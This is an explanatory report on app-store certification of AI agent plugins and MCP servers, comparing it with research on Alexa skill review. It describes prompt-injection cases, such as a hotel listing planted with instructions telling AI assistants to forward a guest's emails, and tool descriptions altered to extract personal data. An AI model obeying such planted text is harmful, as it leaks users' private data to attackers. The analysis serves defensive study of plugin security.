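# App-store vetting of AI agent plugins and the lessons of Alexa skill review

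## What it means to certify a plugin

In plugin vetting, a company reviews a third-party add-on for an AI assistant or agent before listing it. The practice comes from app stores, where a developer submits a product, reviewers compare it with published rules, and the store lists it or sends it back. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and acts by calling tools, which are programs that search, send, buy or delete on the user's behalf. Outside developers build many of these tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon now run reviewed directories of them, and open marketplaces list many more with little or no review.

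A store reviews a plugin once, but users then rely on it for months, and part of what it does may depend on a server that the store neither runs nor sees. A single approval may therefore not cover a plugin whose behaviour changes after release. Amazon met this problem early with Alexa, its voice assistant, for which it certified third-party voice apps, including some that researchers had built to break its rules.

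What certification means matters more now that agents use tools to change things as well as to look things up. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Tools that act directly on the outside world, such as by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein inferred use from downloads, so the figures measure what people install, not how often agents call it. Most of the tools that act on the outside world support medium-stakes work, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

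### Plugins, servers, definitions and skills

A plugin is any third-party add-on that an assistant or agent can call or load. The dominant standard for callable plugins is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is open and lets an AI application find and call outside tools. In July 2026, the project that maintains MCP reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

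An MCP server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or remotely. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a local server typically serves a single client (the part of the AI application that talks to servers), and a remote one serves many.

Each tool comes with a definition: a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, also allows annotations, which are hints about the tool's behavior, but requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. A server can claim that a tool only reads data and then delete the user's files anyway, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on annotations. The definition is the developer's description of the tool, and the code that runs when the tool is called may not match it.

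An agent skill, by contrast, is a folder that, under the Agent Skills standard, holds a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The agent loads only the skill's name and description at start-up and reads the instructions when a task seems to match. It opens any other files only as needed, as Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains. Any scripts run on the user's machine with the user's privileges. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, give the example of a skill called math-calculator, whose script did arithmetic but also gave an attacker control of the computer.

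### How a model calls a tool

Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Client and App Lifecycle*, a guide for developers who want to offer tools through the company's newer assistant, uses a hotel-search tool as its example. The tool accepts a check-in date, a check-out date, a city and a number of guests, and returns a list of hotels.

The client first sends the server a tools/list request, and the server returns its tool definitions. The client passes these to the model. When a user asks for a room for two in Seattle on the night of 18 April, the model compares the request with the tool descriptions, picks search_hotels and writes a call with that name and the arguments (two dates, a city and two adults). The client sends the call to the server, which runs its code and returns a result. In Amazon's sample, the search succeeds but finds no hotels. The client passes the result to the model, which writes an answer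 or makes another call.

The model never sees the code. Kim and Kang (2026) observe in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that an ordinary call doesn't identify which implementation should run; the application selects it later. They found that this can change the result in released software. If a caller requests a new code repository from GitHub's MCP server and leaves the privacy setting blank, version 1.4 makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. A model that had read the newer definition could correctly leave the setting blank to get a private repository, but the user would get a public one if an older copy of the server handled the call.

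The result a plugin returns poses a separate problem. It reaches the model as text, alongside the user's request, and language models cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are following. Text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction is called prompt injection. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite a demonstration in which the attacker put instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. They also cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending information out. Those capabilities may come from three plugins, each harmless alone. A reviewer who tests the hotel search by itself therefore cannot tell how dangerous it will be in a session that also has access to the user's email.

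### Where a plugin's behaviour lives

A plugin's behaviour can come from a package delivered to the user, a server the developer runs, or text the agent fetches while working. Many plugins combine these.

A package is the easiest kind of plugin to review. A skill folder or a locally run MCP server arrives as files, so a reviewer can read them all, run the scripts on an isolated machine and keep a copy. If the store distributes that exact copy, the developer cannot change the files without submitting new ones. Reading the files does not settle everything, however. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classes skills as only partly verifiable before use and tools as verifiable by schema. That contrast overstates how verifiable tools are, because a schema governs the form of a call and not what the code does with it.

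Fixing a plugin's version also does not guarantee that its behavior will stay the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the responses of 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers, then repeated the same inputs over eleven weeks without changing the versions. Seven tools changed their responses, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. The sample is small, and a changed response need not be harmful. But a package may depend on other packages or a remote service, which can change even when the package's own version is fixed.

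When a plugin runs on a remote server, the reviewer sees the tool definition and the replies to any test calls made during the review. The code that produces those replies (the back end) usually stays with the developer, who can replace it at any time without submitting anything to the store. The definition can change too. The Model Context Protocol specification allows the list of tools to change over time, and recommends but does not require that servers notify subscribed clients when it does. A store can request the list again and compare the new definitions with the old, but this comparison doesn't reveal changes to the back end. Kim and Kang tested two releases of DBHub, a database tool, in its read-only mode. The older release altered the database and the newer one refused the same call, but the definition did not show the difference. This change was a repair, and a store that forbade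 all changes would also block repairs like it.

A review gives the least assurance about fetched text, such as a hotel's description of itself, a guest's comment, or a web page that a skill directs the agent to consult. Reviewers can do no more than sample this text as it appears on the day. It can change afterwards without the store or the developer knowing, since anyone able to post a comment may be its author.

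MCP servers often change after they are published. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the official MCP registry in August 2026, found 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 51% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions, and 370 had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan supposes that most of those moves were routine migrations, but nobody can confirm this from the registry, where a migration looks the same as a takeover. The registry also does not record tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with changing servers, found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of servers' original tools by the latest version.

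### What a certificate asserts

Certification has a settled meaning outside software stores. Gaia-X, a European association for data infrastructure, defines it in *Certification* as attestation by a third party. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that specified requirements have demonstrably been met, according to the international standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020 as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*. The standard adds that the statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. A store fits the third party's role only loosely, because although it is neither the developer nor the user, it gains from a full catalogue.

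A certificate is a claim that an object *O* met requirements *R* under tests *T* at time *t*, and it covers only that object, those requirements, those tests and that time.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, tie each certificate to a specific version. CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a certificate for version 1.0 does not cover version 1.0.1. The developer can ask to extend the certificate to the updated product, which requires either certificate maintenance or a re-evaluation under CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), the rules of the Swedish certification body. Plugin stores face a problem that the Common Criteria mostly avoid. If reviewers tested only a remote server's replies, they never had the software itself, and they may be unable to tell later whether it has changed.

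ISO/IEC cautions in a draft of the Common Criteria standard that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties and methods it involved. For example, Chen and colleagues altered a number of tools, then tried to detect the changes by comparing the tools' responses with those of the originals on a stored bank of test inputs. Two of the altered tools passed every time because they answered every test input exactly as the originals did, but they corrupted the calls that an agent actually made.

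A user who sees a badge in the store six months after the review takes it to mean that the plugin meets the requirements now. That conclusion depends on two assumptions the certificate does not establish: that the tests were good evidence that the plugin met the requirements, and that the plugin has not changed in any respect the requirements cover.

People may also take a certificate to vouch for four different things: the developer's identity, the plugin's content, its security and its future behaviour. A plugin can be sound in one of these respects and not in the others. The official MCP registry checks identity. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a publisher must prove control of the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name, and the registry leaves security scanning to others. It will remove malware, but under the Model Context Protocol moderation policy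 it keeps servers with known kinds of security weakness, and it advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A verified name on the hotel search would show who published it. Checking the content means asking whether the tool does what its listing promises and follows the store's rules on matters such as advertising or adult material. Checking security means looking for hostile code and for flaws that an outsider could exploit.

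Tests during review cannot observe a plugin's future behaviour. Approval still has some predictive value, because a developer with a verified name has something to lose, and a store can bind developers by contract and remove those who break their word. But that assurance comes from the contract and from somebody being willing to enforce it, which requires somebody to notice the breach. The tests add little against a dishonest developer, who only needs to behave well until the review is over.

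### One hotel search, three changes

Suppose a store has approved a hotel search plugin whose description on the day of the review was "Find hotels by city, dates and number of guests."

The developer now adds a sentence telling the model to put the traveller's full name and home address in the city field. The server's code doesn't have to change. Any client that picks up the new definition will start sending the extra data, because the model treats the description as guidance on how to use the tool. Some clients don't pick it up immediately. Amazon, for example, registers a plugin's tools at deployment, and customers receive an update only after the developer deploys again. Anyone who kept the old definition can find the change by comparing it with the new one.

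A server's behavior can change while its description stays the same. For example, a hotel-search server could begin to rank hotels by the commission they pay and copy each search, including the dates the user will be away from home, to a data broker. The new ranking would change the replies, but an observer would have to distinguish this from ordinary changes in price and availability. The copying would have no visible effect, and Chen and colleagues concede that their method, which compares responses, cannot detect this kind of leak. Such changes are called a "rug pull" when the developer makes them maliciously. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, includes swapping a description after a security review in the same category.

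An approved plugin can also pass on malicious instructions when its developer has changed nothing. For example, a hotel could edit its own listing to add a line telling AI assistants to forward the guest's recent emails to an address "for verification". The plugin's definition and code are still exactly those that the store approved, and its reply still has the right format. Whether this causes harm depends on how well the model resists prompt injection and whether the same session includes a tool that can read and send email.

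The worth of an approval, for this tool or any other, depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What did the reviewers examine: the files, the tool definition, a few replies from the server, or only the developer's identity?
2. What could change afterwards without a new review?
3. Who would notice? The user sees a plausible list of hotels in all three cases, so it would have to be a client that compares definitions, a store that tests again, or an outside researcher.
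4. What happened then? The store might have reviewed the plugin again, withdrawn it from the listing or disabled it for people who had already installed it, and it might have taken an hour or a year to do so.

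## How Alexa tested skills before release

Amazon calls Alexa's third-party voice apps "skills", though they are unrelated to agent skills. Its certification team had to approve each one before it appeared in the Alexa store, which held more than 100,000 skills by 2020. Amazon published its requirements but said less about how strictly it applied them, so several groups of researchers submitted their own skills, often with deliberate faults, and recorded which ones Amazon approved.

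### What the developer submitted

A skill has a front end, which the developer registers with Amazon, and a back end, which produces the answers. The front end is mainly the interaction model, a list of what people can say to the skill. For a hotel skill, the developer might define an intent (a request that the skill can handle) called FindHotel, with sample utterances such as "find me a room in Seattle". The city would be a slot, a blank that the user fills in. The developer also chooses an invocation name, the phrase that opens the skill.

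When someone speaks to the skill, the device sends the recording to Amazon's cloud. Software there turns the speech into text, matches it to an intent and sends the intent and slot values to the back end, which returns a reply for Alexa to read aloud. *Security Vetting Process of Smart-home Assistant Applications* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the device never contacts the back end directly. The interaction model does much the same job as a tool definition in MCP.

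The developer then wrote a store listing and filled in a Privacy & Compliance form, stating whether the skill collected personal information, carried advertising, sold anything or targeted children under 13. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the certification team used these answers to decide whether the skill needed a privacy policy and whether the rules for children's skills applied. A developer who declared that a skill collected no personal information did not have to supply a privacy policy.

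### What Amazon checked

A submitted skill went through automated checks and then joined a queue for the certification team, according to Amazon's *Five common errors why Alexa skills don't get certified* (2022). The team applied four sets of requirements:

- Policy. Amazon's *Policy Requirements for Alexa Skills* ban hate speech, false medical claims and most advertising, among much else, and forbid skills for children to collect any personal information.
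- Security. Testers checked the connection to the back end and any link to a user's account. If the skill requested personal data, they looked for a privacy policy that explained how the developer would handle it.
- Functionality. The skill had to work, and to do what its store page described. Testers tried the example phrases on that page.
- Voice interface. The skill had to give relevant answers even when the user stayed silent or said something unexpected.

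People did much of the testing. In *After pressing "submit for review"* (2020), Daniel Siewert of Amazon described testers who acted like ordinary users, speaking to the skill in their own voices on several kinds of device. They followed a common test plan, and teams in different countries tested the same skill if the developer wanted to publish it there. Amazon then cross-checked their findings and sent the developer either an approval or a list of required changes. Developers could fix a failed skill and resubmit it.

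Amazon's 2022 list of common reasons for failure is mostly about usability: unclear descriptions, irrelevant replies, example phrases that did not work, missing test accounts, and sessions that stayed open after the skill had finished. None of the five reasons involves harmful content or the misuse of data. This may be because most developers who submit skills are trying to make something that works and have no wish to deceive reviewers.

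Hu and colleagues tested Amazon's automated security checks in September 2019. They built six versions of a back end, most with a deliberate fault, and tried each with three kinds of web certificate. Amazon's system typically sent about 30 test requests to a back end that was online. It rejected back ends that had an invalid certificate or answered requests without checking Amazon's digital signature. But it passed those that checked the signature and ignored the application ID, which identifies the skill a request is meant for.

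Attackers could exploit that omission because Amazon signed the requests for every skill with the same key. An attacker could register a skill, use it to obtain a signed request, and replay that request to another developer's back end, which would accept it as coming from Amazon. The team submitted a skill with this weakness and a second weakness that exposed the skill's database to the human reviewers at Amazon and Google. Both were mistakes a careless developer might make, and the team did not try to conceal them. Both companies approved the skill within two weeks, and neither commented on its security.

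### Why reviewers had to talk to the skill

Developers could run a skill's back end on their own servers, and certification did not include a review of its source code. *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with Android, where developers upload an app's code to the store. For a skill, Amazon's reviewers had the interaction model, the listing, the form and the skill's replies when they spoke to it.

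Testing a skill by talking to it is slow. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) describes a skill as a set of states with permitted moves between them. A taxi skill, for example, may accept an order only after the user has given an address. Reviewers had a list of the intents but not the order in which they could occur, so they had to discover it through conversation. They might also have to answer a quiz question correctly to reach the next part of a game. Software could try more paths, but it would have to understand each reply well enough to choose a suitable response. The number of paths also grows quickly with each turn. A skill that offers four choices at each turn has 1,024 possible five-turn conversations.

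The architecture is only part of the explanation. Of the 234 Alexa skills that Cheng and colleagues submitted, 203 were Alexa-hosted, meaning that Amazon supplied the back-end server. Amazon locked the code of such skills against editing during review, but the team saw no sign that anyone had examined it. They recommended that the platforms require developers to grant permission to view the code. For these skills, Amazon seems to have lacked permission to read the code, or a practice of reading it, more than the technical means to do so.

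### The experiment with 234 skills and 381 actions

Cheng and colleagues tested how hard it was to get skills certified when they plainly broke the rules. They compiled 55 content and privacy policies from Amazon's rules for skills and Google's rules for actions, as Google called voice apps for its Assistant. Between April 2019 and July 2020, they submitted 234 Alexa skills and 381 Google actions, each of which broke one policy. Five security researchers confirmed the violations.

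The team made most of the violations easy to find. Many of the skills stated one fact and ended, and the forbidden content was among a few possible replies. Others told stories and asked for personal information in the first sentence. Skills with the riskiest content began with a warning that they contained policy-violating material for testing. The team removed the violation once a skill had passed, deleted any data collected, and used the store's statistics to check that no member of the public had heard it.

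Amazon certified 193 of the 234 skills (82%) on first submission. It rejected the other 41, nine of them for user interface faults, so its first review caught a policy violation in at most 32 skills, about 14%. The team then added a counter to the back end of the rejected skills so that the violation would appear only after a set number of sessions, such as five. Amazon certified 38 of these skills on the second submission and the other three on a later one.

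| | Submitted | Eventually certified |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Google certified 148 of the 381 actions, or 39%. The other 233 never passed, even when the team used the same counter trick.

The 100% figure for Alexa measures what a persistent developer could achieve, and the 82% figure is the better guide to a single review. The team reports no trials with skills that obeyed the rules, so the results don't show how often either company rejected acceptable ones. The test skills were simple and did not resemble serious malware. They broke rules about content and privacy but did not control locks or other home devices. A more elaborate skill would have given reviewers more to examine, but it would also have given its developer more places to hide a violation.

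Amazon's review did catch some faults. *SkillScanner* (2023), which presents a program that inspects a skill's code for policy violations, compared the source code of 93 skills with the versions in the store. In 14 of them, the source code lacked a privacy policy or had an invalid invocation name, but the published version did not have the fault. The paper suggests that certification may have forced the repairs. A reviewer can see both faults on the submission forms without talking to the skill.

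Users expected more thorough vetting than this. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 203 people, about half of them Alexa users and half Google Assistant users. Among the Alexa users, 71% said they "definitely" or "probably" trusted the company to detect inappropriate content, as did 90% of the Google users. More than 90% of each group thought malicious apps should be stopped before publication.

### Why the violations passed

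The team could not watch the reviewers, so it inferred their methods from the verdicts and the back end's records. It attributed missed violations mainly to the small number of test conversations. Reviewers normally heard fewer than three replies from a skill, so they would usually miss a violation in a later reply.

Verdicts on identical skills also differed. One Alexa skill, Surprising Art Facts, contained hate speech directed at the user's appearance. Amazon rejected it first under a rule for all skills, then under a rule for children's skills, and approved the same content on the third submission. Google rejected one copy of an action and certified another. In *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant*, Seymour, Abdi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 developers who had no interest in breaking the rules. These developers saw certification as arbitrary, inconsistent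 and open to influence by anyone with a contact inside the company. Several had found ways to have less of their app checked.

Amazon also seemed to trust developers' answers on the Privacy & Compliance form. It rejected skills whose developers admitted a violation, but would probably pass a skill with the same violation if the developer denied it. In one children's skill, the team named the slots "my_name" and "my_lastname" and wrote a sample utterance that used both, but stated on the form that the skill did not collect personal information. Amazon certified the skill even though the database later showed that the tester, human or automated, had entered full names.

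Amazon also did not appear to look for copies or suspicious patterns. Cheng and colleagues published several identical skills and reused the same templates and variable names across their 11 developer accounts. They once submitted 20 skills from a single account within ten minutes, each breaking a different policy, and Amazon approved all 20 the same day. They concluded that reviewers were not checking the interaction model. Yet Amazon tells developers in *Voice Interface and User Experience Testing for a Custom Skill* that its team checks the intents, sample utterances and custom slot values. Both may be true if reviewers checked the interaction model for usability but did not treat a slot for surnames as a privacy concern.

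Some approvals that looked careless may have followed an unwritten rule. In *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024) submitted skills that asked for personal data without the formal permission that Amazon's documentation requires. Amazon rejected one that offered kind words and asked for the user's phone number, because the number was unrelated to what the skill did. Amazon approved the skill after the researchers changed it to ask for the user's full name and use it in a greeting. It also approved a skill that asked for a phone number or email address to send a message there. Le and colleagues infer that reviewers allowed any request for data that fitted the skill's purpose. This would explain why story skills could ask children for their names, even though Amazon's written policy forbade children's skills from collecting any personal information.

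A developer can also easily pass a test of relevance by giving a plausible reason for requesting the data. Su and colleagues built a skill called Susu Assistant that requested the user's name, address, phone number and email, along with their shopping and to-do lists. It only read these details back. According to its description, it was for elderly people and others who forget their own information, and Amazon certified it.

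### How much a few test sessions can find

Suppose that a violation appears with probability *p* each time somebody opens a skill. One test session misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent sessions all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that a tester meets it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the skill gives the forbidden reply one time in ten and the tester opens it three times, the chance of seeing that reply at least once is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The table lists the chance for other values.

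| Violation appears in | Found in 3 sessions | Found in 10 sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of sessions | 88% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% of sessions | 27% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% of sessions | 3% | 10% | 299 |

A tester needs roughly 3/*p* sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a rare violation that appears in a fraction *p* of sessions. For a violation that appears in 1% of sessions, the exact number is 299. Few stores could hold that many test conversations with every skill, but users soon have that many once it is public. Three tests will miss such a violation 97% of the time, and if people then open the skill 10,000 times, about 100 of those sessions will contain it.

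The formula assumes that every session carries the same risk, but the team's counter broke that assumption. If the violation appears only after the *k*th session, a reviewer who stops at *k* has no chance of finding it. The developer can estimate *k* from earlier tests, because the back end can record the requests each test produces. Cheng and colleagues set their thresholds based on earlier submissions. If a store doubles the number of tests, the developer only has to choose a higher threshold, whereas a reviewer who could read the code would see the counter at once.

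Such a skill can behave differently after release even though nobody has altered it. The certified code already contains the counter and the forbidden reply, so requiring re-certification after every change would not catch it.

Too few sessions cannot explain all of the results. Some certified skills broke the rules in their first reply, so *p* was 1 and one session was enough to expose the violation. The reviewer must have failed to recognise it or decided to let it pass. If a reviewer who meets a violation acts on it with probability *q*, the chance of a rejection becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*k*. Over three sessions, a reviewer who always hears the forbidden reply but acts on it one time in ten is as likely to reject the skill as one who always acts on the reply but hears it in only a tenth of sessions. Extra sessions help even less if the reviewer misunderstands the policy, since the same mistake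 will recur in each. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommended better training for reviewers as well as more testing.

Wang, Chen and Wang, in *Demystifying the Vetting Process of Voice-controlled Skills on Markets*, studied the review by submitting skills that asked questions designed to reveal whether a person or a program was answering. They too used what they learned about the testers' habits to get sensitive behaviour past review.

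### What Google's stricter rules achieved

Google demanded more of developers before the review began than Amazon did. Every action needed a privacy policy, whatever the developer said about data. Each action's name had to sound different from all the others, while Amazon let many skills share a name. Google limited an account to 12 projects unless the developer asked for more, and Amazon set no limit. Cheng and colleagues suspect, without direct evidence of Amazon's motives, that it was lenient partly because it wanted a large catalogue. They also point out that both companies rewarded developers for producing several apps.

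The privacy policy rule did little by itself. The team met it by attaching the sentence "We don't collect any information" to its actions, including those that did collect information. Google still rejected 20 of the 25 children's actions that gathered personal data, and all ten general actions that requested details such as passport or bank account numbers. Amazon certified all seven of the skills equivalent to the children's actions. The difference must lie in the review, because the actions Google rejected also had false privacy policies.

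Google was much stricter with actions for children. Eight of the policies covered matters such as drugs, gambling, terrorism and bomb-making. According to the paper's appendix, Google certified none of the 23 children's actions that broke these policies, but 20 of the 45 in general categories. (The team's web page, *Google Assistant*, shows gambling actions that Google had approved for children, so the team may have classed some actions differently in the appendix.) Google certified six of the 15 children's actions that broke the ban on advertising. It also certified ten of the 11 general actions that made false or misleading medical claims. A false cure can be harder to spot than a request for a passport number, because the reviewer may need medical knowledge.

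The gap between the two companies is only a rough measure of their diligence, because the team sent them different mixes of violations. Among the children's apps, 27% of the Google actions collected personal data or contained unsuitable material, compared with 10% of the Alexa skills, and Google was good at catching both. Without those actions, Google still certified only 39 of the remaining 131, or 30%, compared with Amazon's 100%. The warnings that the team added to its riskier apps may also have inflated Google's rejection rate. Google rejected some of these actions because they looked like unfinished tests, so its reviewers may not have noticed the violations. Amazon's reviewers heard similar warnings and certified the skills.

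Google's review was strict but often quick. In 2020 about half of its verdicts arrived within an hour, while Amazon usually took up to a day. The strictness did not extend to security. Google did not require a back end to verify that requests came from Google, and Hu and colleagues found that it ran no automated tests of the back end.

### How the companies responded

Cheng and colleagues reported their findings to both companies. Amazon replied it had added further certification checks, but didn't give enough detail for an outsider to judge them. Google said it would keep improving its processes. It also paid the team a bounty for reporting an offending action already in its store and a weakness in how actions could change after approval.

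Amazon has since changed the review that the 2019 and 2020 figures describe. By May 2024, its policy allowed only approved developers to publish custom skills for children, a restriction missing from the rules that Cheng and colleagues tested. Le and colleagues found that Amazon had also begun to retest skills after publication, and that it triggered a common intent ten times, enough to expose a violation timed to appear after the fifth or tenth interaction. Nobody has published a repeat of the 234-skill experiment against the newer checks. Amazon still certifies third-party products for Alexa+, the assistant's successor, under new rules for what it now calls add-ons.

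## What happened to Alexa skills after release

After Amazon certified a skill, its developer could not change the front end without another review but could replace the back end at any time. Researchers replaced the back ends of their own skills to collect data that the skills had not requested during review. Other researchers audited the live store and found thousands of skills that broke Amazon's rules, but little evidence that those skills had harmed anyone.

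### What Amazon froze and what it left open

Amazon's developer guide *Submit Alexa Skills for Certification*, last updated in October 2025, still describes this split. When a developer submits a skill, Amazon saves a snapshot of its configuration. Once the skill is live, nobody can edit that configuration. Amazon creates a separate development copy, and to add an intent, a developer changes that copy and submits it for certification. The old version stays live until the new one replaces it, and the developer can go back to an earlier snapshot.

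The rules for the back end are much looser. In its guide, Amazon advises developers to test code changes on a separate server to avoid disrupting users of the live skill, but it does not tell them to submit those changes for review. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, by Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, also reports that a change to the configuration or interaction model restarts the whole verification process, but a change to the back end does not. Directories of MCP servers now also let developers change back-end code without another review.

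Letting developers change the code is useful because some skills, such as those that report the weather, need new answers every day. In an undated post written after 2015, Amazon acknowledged that developers could change a skill without republishing it and said it would sometimes encourage this. But the rule doesn't distinguish a corrected forecast from a new question about where the user lives.

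Cheng and colleagues found that Amazon lifted its lock on the code of skills it hosted itself after certifying them. Amazon could presumably have closed the gap for these skills by keeping the code locked and reviewing each change, though this would have slowed updates.

Amazon re-certifies some skills because time has passed, but only before release. If a developer has a skill certified and chooses a later publication date, Amazon puts it through certification again before publishing it. The guide sets no date for re-certifying a skill that is already live.

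### From a first name to a full name

The frozen interaction model limited what a developer could collect by changing the back end. Alexa's cloud passes a user's words to the back end only if they match an intent the developer has defined. Suppose a certified hotel skill has a single slot, for a city. Its developer could change the back end to make Alexa ask for the guest's home address, but the skill would have no slot for a full address, so the answer would probably never reach the developer. To collect it reliably, the developer would have needed to include a suitable slot before certification, when a reviewer could have seen it.

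Cheng and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would object to such a slot. They built a children's skill with a custom slot that accepted first names, surnames, cities and streets. The version they submitted asked only for a first name, which they considered acceptable under the rules, and Amazon certified it. They then changed the question in the back end so that the skill asked for several other kinds of personal information. In their own trial, the skill obtained a full name and saved it to a database.

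Some information, such as passwords, would have been harder to collect this way. The team explained that a developer would have to train a slot on many combinations of letters, digits and symbols, which should look suspicious to anyone who inspected it. Google's platform offered less protection because it had a ready-made field type that accepted any words. Google removed that type from its developer console after the team reported the problem.

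Lentzsch and colleagues independently demonstrated the gap with a trip-planning skill. They included an intent for phone numbers that the conversation never reached during review. After Amazon published the skill, they changed the back end to ask users for their numbers, supposedly to text them the itinerary.

A reviewer could catch that trick by looking for intents that the skill never uses. Le and colleagues point out a harder case, in which the skill needs the slot for its normal function. A number-guessing game, for example, must accept numbers. Freezing the slot limits players' answers to numbers, but the developer can still change the question to ask for a phone number.

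### What audits found in the live store

To look for violations among skills already in the store, Cheng and colleagues examined Alexa's children's category, which held 3,401 skills in July 2020. They could not test them all by hand, so they chose 755 that seemed more likely to have problems: 461 with a privacy policy, which suggested that they might collect data, and 294 with ratings below three stars. They recorded the skills' replies, used a program to search them for phrases associated with violations, and checked the results themselves.

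The researchers found 31 skills that violated Amazon's policies. Eighteen asked for personal information such as a name, age or zip code, nine carried advertising or sent children to outside content, and four asked for a five-star rating. Another 34 skills did not work. The violations amount to 4% of the sample, but this doesn't estimate the rate for the whole category, because the team picked suspicious skills and did not measure how many violations its program missed. In Google's much smaller children's category, the team tested all 114 actions and found one violation.

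Larger audits needed software that could converse with skills. For *SkillExplorer*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2020) built a system that found phrases to open a skill, interpreted its questions and generated answers to continue the conversation. They ran it on 28,904 Alexa skills and 1,897 Google actions. Of these, 1,141 requested private information without following the platforms' requirements, and 68 kept listening after the user told them to stop.

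*SkillDetective* covered more rules and more skills. Its program learned from questions and answers taken from published skill code, and recorded which paths through each conversation it had explored. It also checked images and recorded audio, which earlier tools had ignored. *SkillDetective* tested 54,055 Alexa skills against 52 policies and found that 6,079, or 11%, broke at least one, including 244 in the children's category. The same program found violations in 175 of 5,583 Google actions, or 3%. Google's stricter review may explain the lower rate, though the two stores may also have held different kinds of apps.

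*SkillVet* (Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues, 2021) compared the data that skills collect with their privacy policies, for skills that requested formal permission to read data from the user's Amazon account. Its dataset, gathered in July 2020, had 199,295 listings from 11 national marketplaces, covering 112,029 different skills. Fewer than 3% of skills requested any permissions. Of those, about 43% had privacy policies that did not account for some or all of the data.

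Some skills fell out of compliance even though nobody had changed them. In *Measuring Alexa Skill Privacy Practices across Three Years*, Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2022) followed 447 skills whose policies fully covered their permissions in 2019. A year later, 80 of them no longer had a readable policy because the link or the page it led to was dead. In 2021 the team found a skill called Praise Me whose privacy link led to a pornographic site. Amazon's certification team checks that such links work, but Amazon doesn't control the linked pages, which can change or disappear at any time.

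### Why developers broke the rules

Many violations probably began as mistakes. *SkillScanner* used a program to check the source code of 2,451 skills on GitHub and found 1,328 violations in 786 of them. About a third of the violations came from copied code. Some of that code came from 42 sample skills in accounts that appeared to be Amazon's, and it led to 81 violations in other people's skills. Some of the code checked may not have been in the store, so the figures are better evidence of how developers work than of what users encountered.

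The same researchers surveyed 34 skill developers in August 2022. All but one claimed to be at least somewhat aware that Amazon had policies. But when shown examples, only 13 recognised that a skill may not ask for a five-star rating, and only one that it may not offer to predict a baby's gender. They also wrongly reported violations 21 times when asked about three skills that broke no rule. The respondents were a small, self-selected group from the 1,568 developers whose addresses the team had collected. Even so, their answers suggest that Amazon could have prevented many violations by explaining its rules better.

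### Violations and harm

The number of violations is a poor measure of danger. More than half of the Alexa skills that *SkillDetective* found breaking Amazon's rules (3,473) asked users for a good rating. Amazon has reason to forbid this, because ratings help people choose skills, but the request does very little harm to the user who hears it. Only 623 skills, about 1% of those tested, broke rules on collecting personal data.

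Even a forbidden request for data may be innocent. A skill that asks for a child's name, uses it in a story and discards it breaks the same rule as one that sells the name. An auditor who talks to both hears the same question and cannot see what either back end does with the answer. Le and colleagues tried to distinguish innocent requests from harmful ones by checking whether each request made sense. Of 637 skills that asked for personal information, they judged 141 suspicious because the skill had neither requested permission nor described a function that needed the data. One offered tips on pest control and asked for a phone number. Such a request is a reason to investigate, but the company might simply have wanted to call a potential customer back.

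The 68 skills that kept listening came closer to harm, because their users had tried to end the conversation. In a review reproduced by Le and colleagues, a customer also reports that a live skill called The Bartender had worked properly but then began asking for the user's phone number. This single review doesn't show what the developer did with the numbers.

Lentzsch and colleagues looked for a more deliberate abuse, in which a developer gives a skill a name that sounds like another skill's to capture that skill's users. They found no substantial malicious use of the technique. Developers mostly gave similar-sounding names to their own skills, to improve the chance that Alexa would open one of them.

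Many of the offending skills may also have had few users. Only 880 of the 3,401 children's skills had any ratings or reviews, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that most skills in the store went unused. The harm was probably much smaller than one would expect from the number of violations, but none of these studies measured it.

### How much Amazon retested

In its post to developers, Amazon wrote that its certification team "regularly retests the entire live skill catalog". It said it did this because developers control the server, and that it wanted to make sure the basic experience was maintained.

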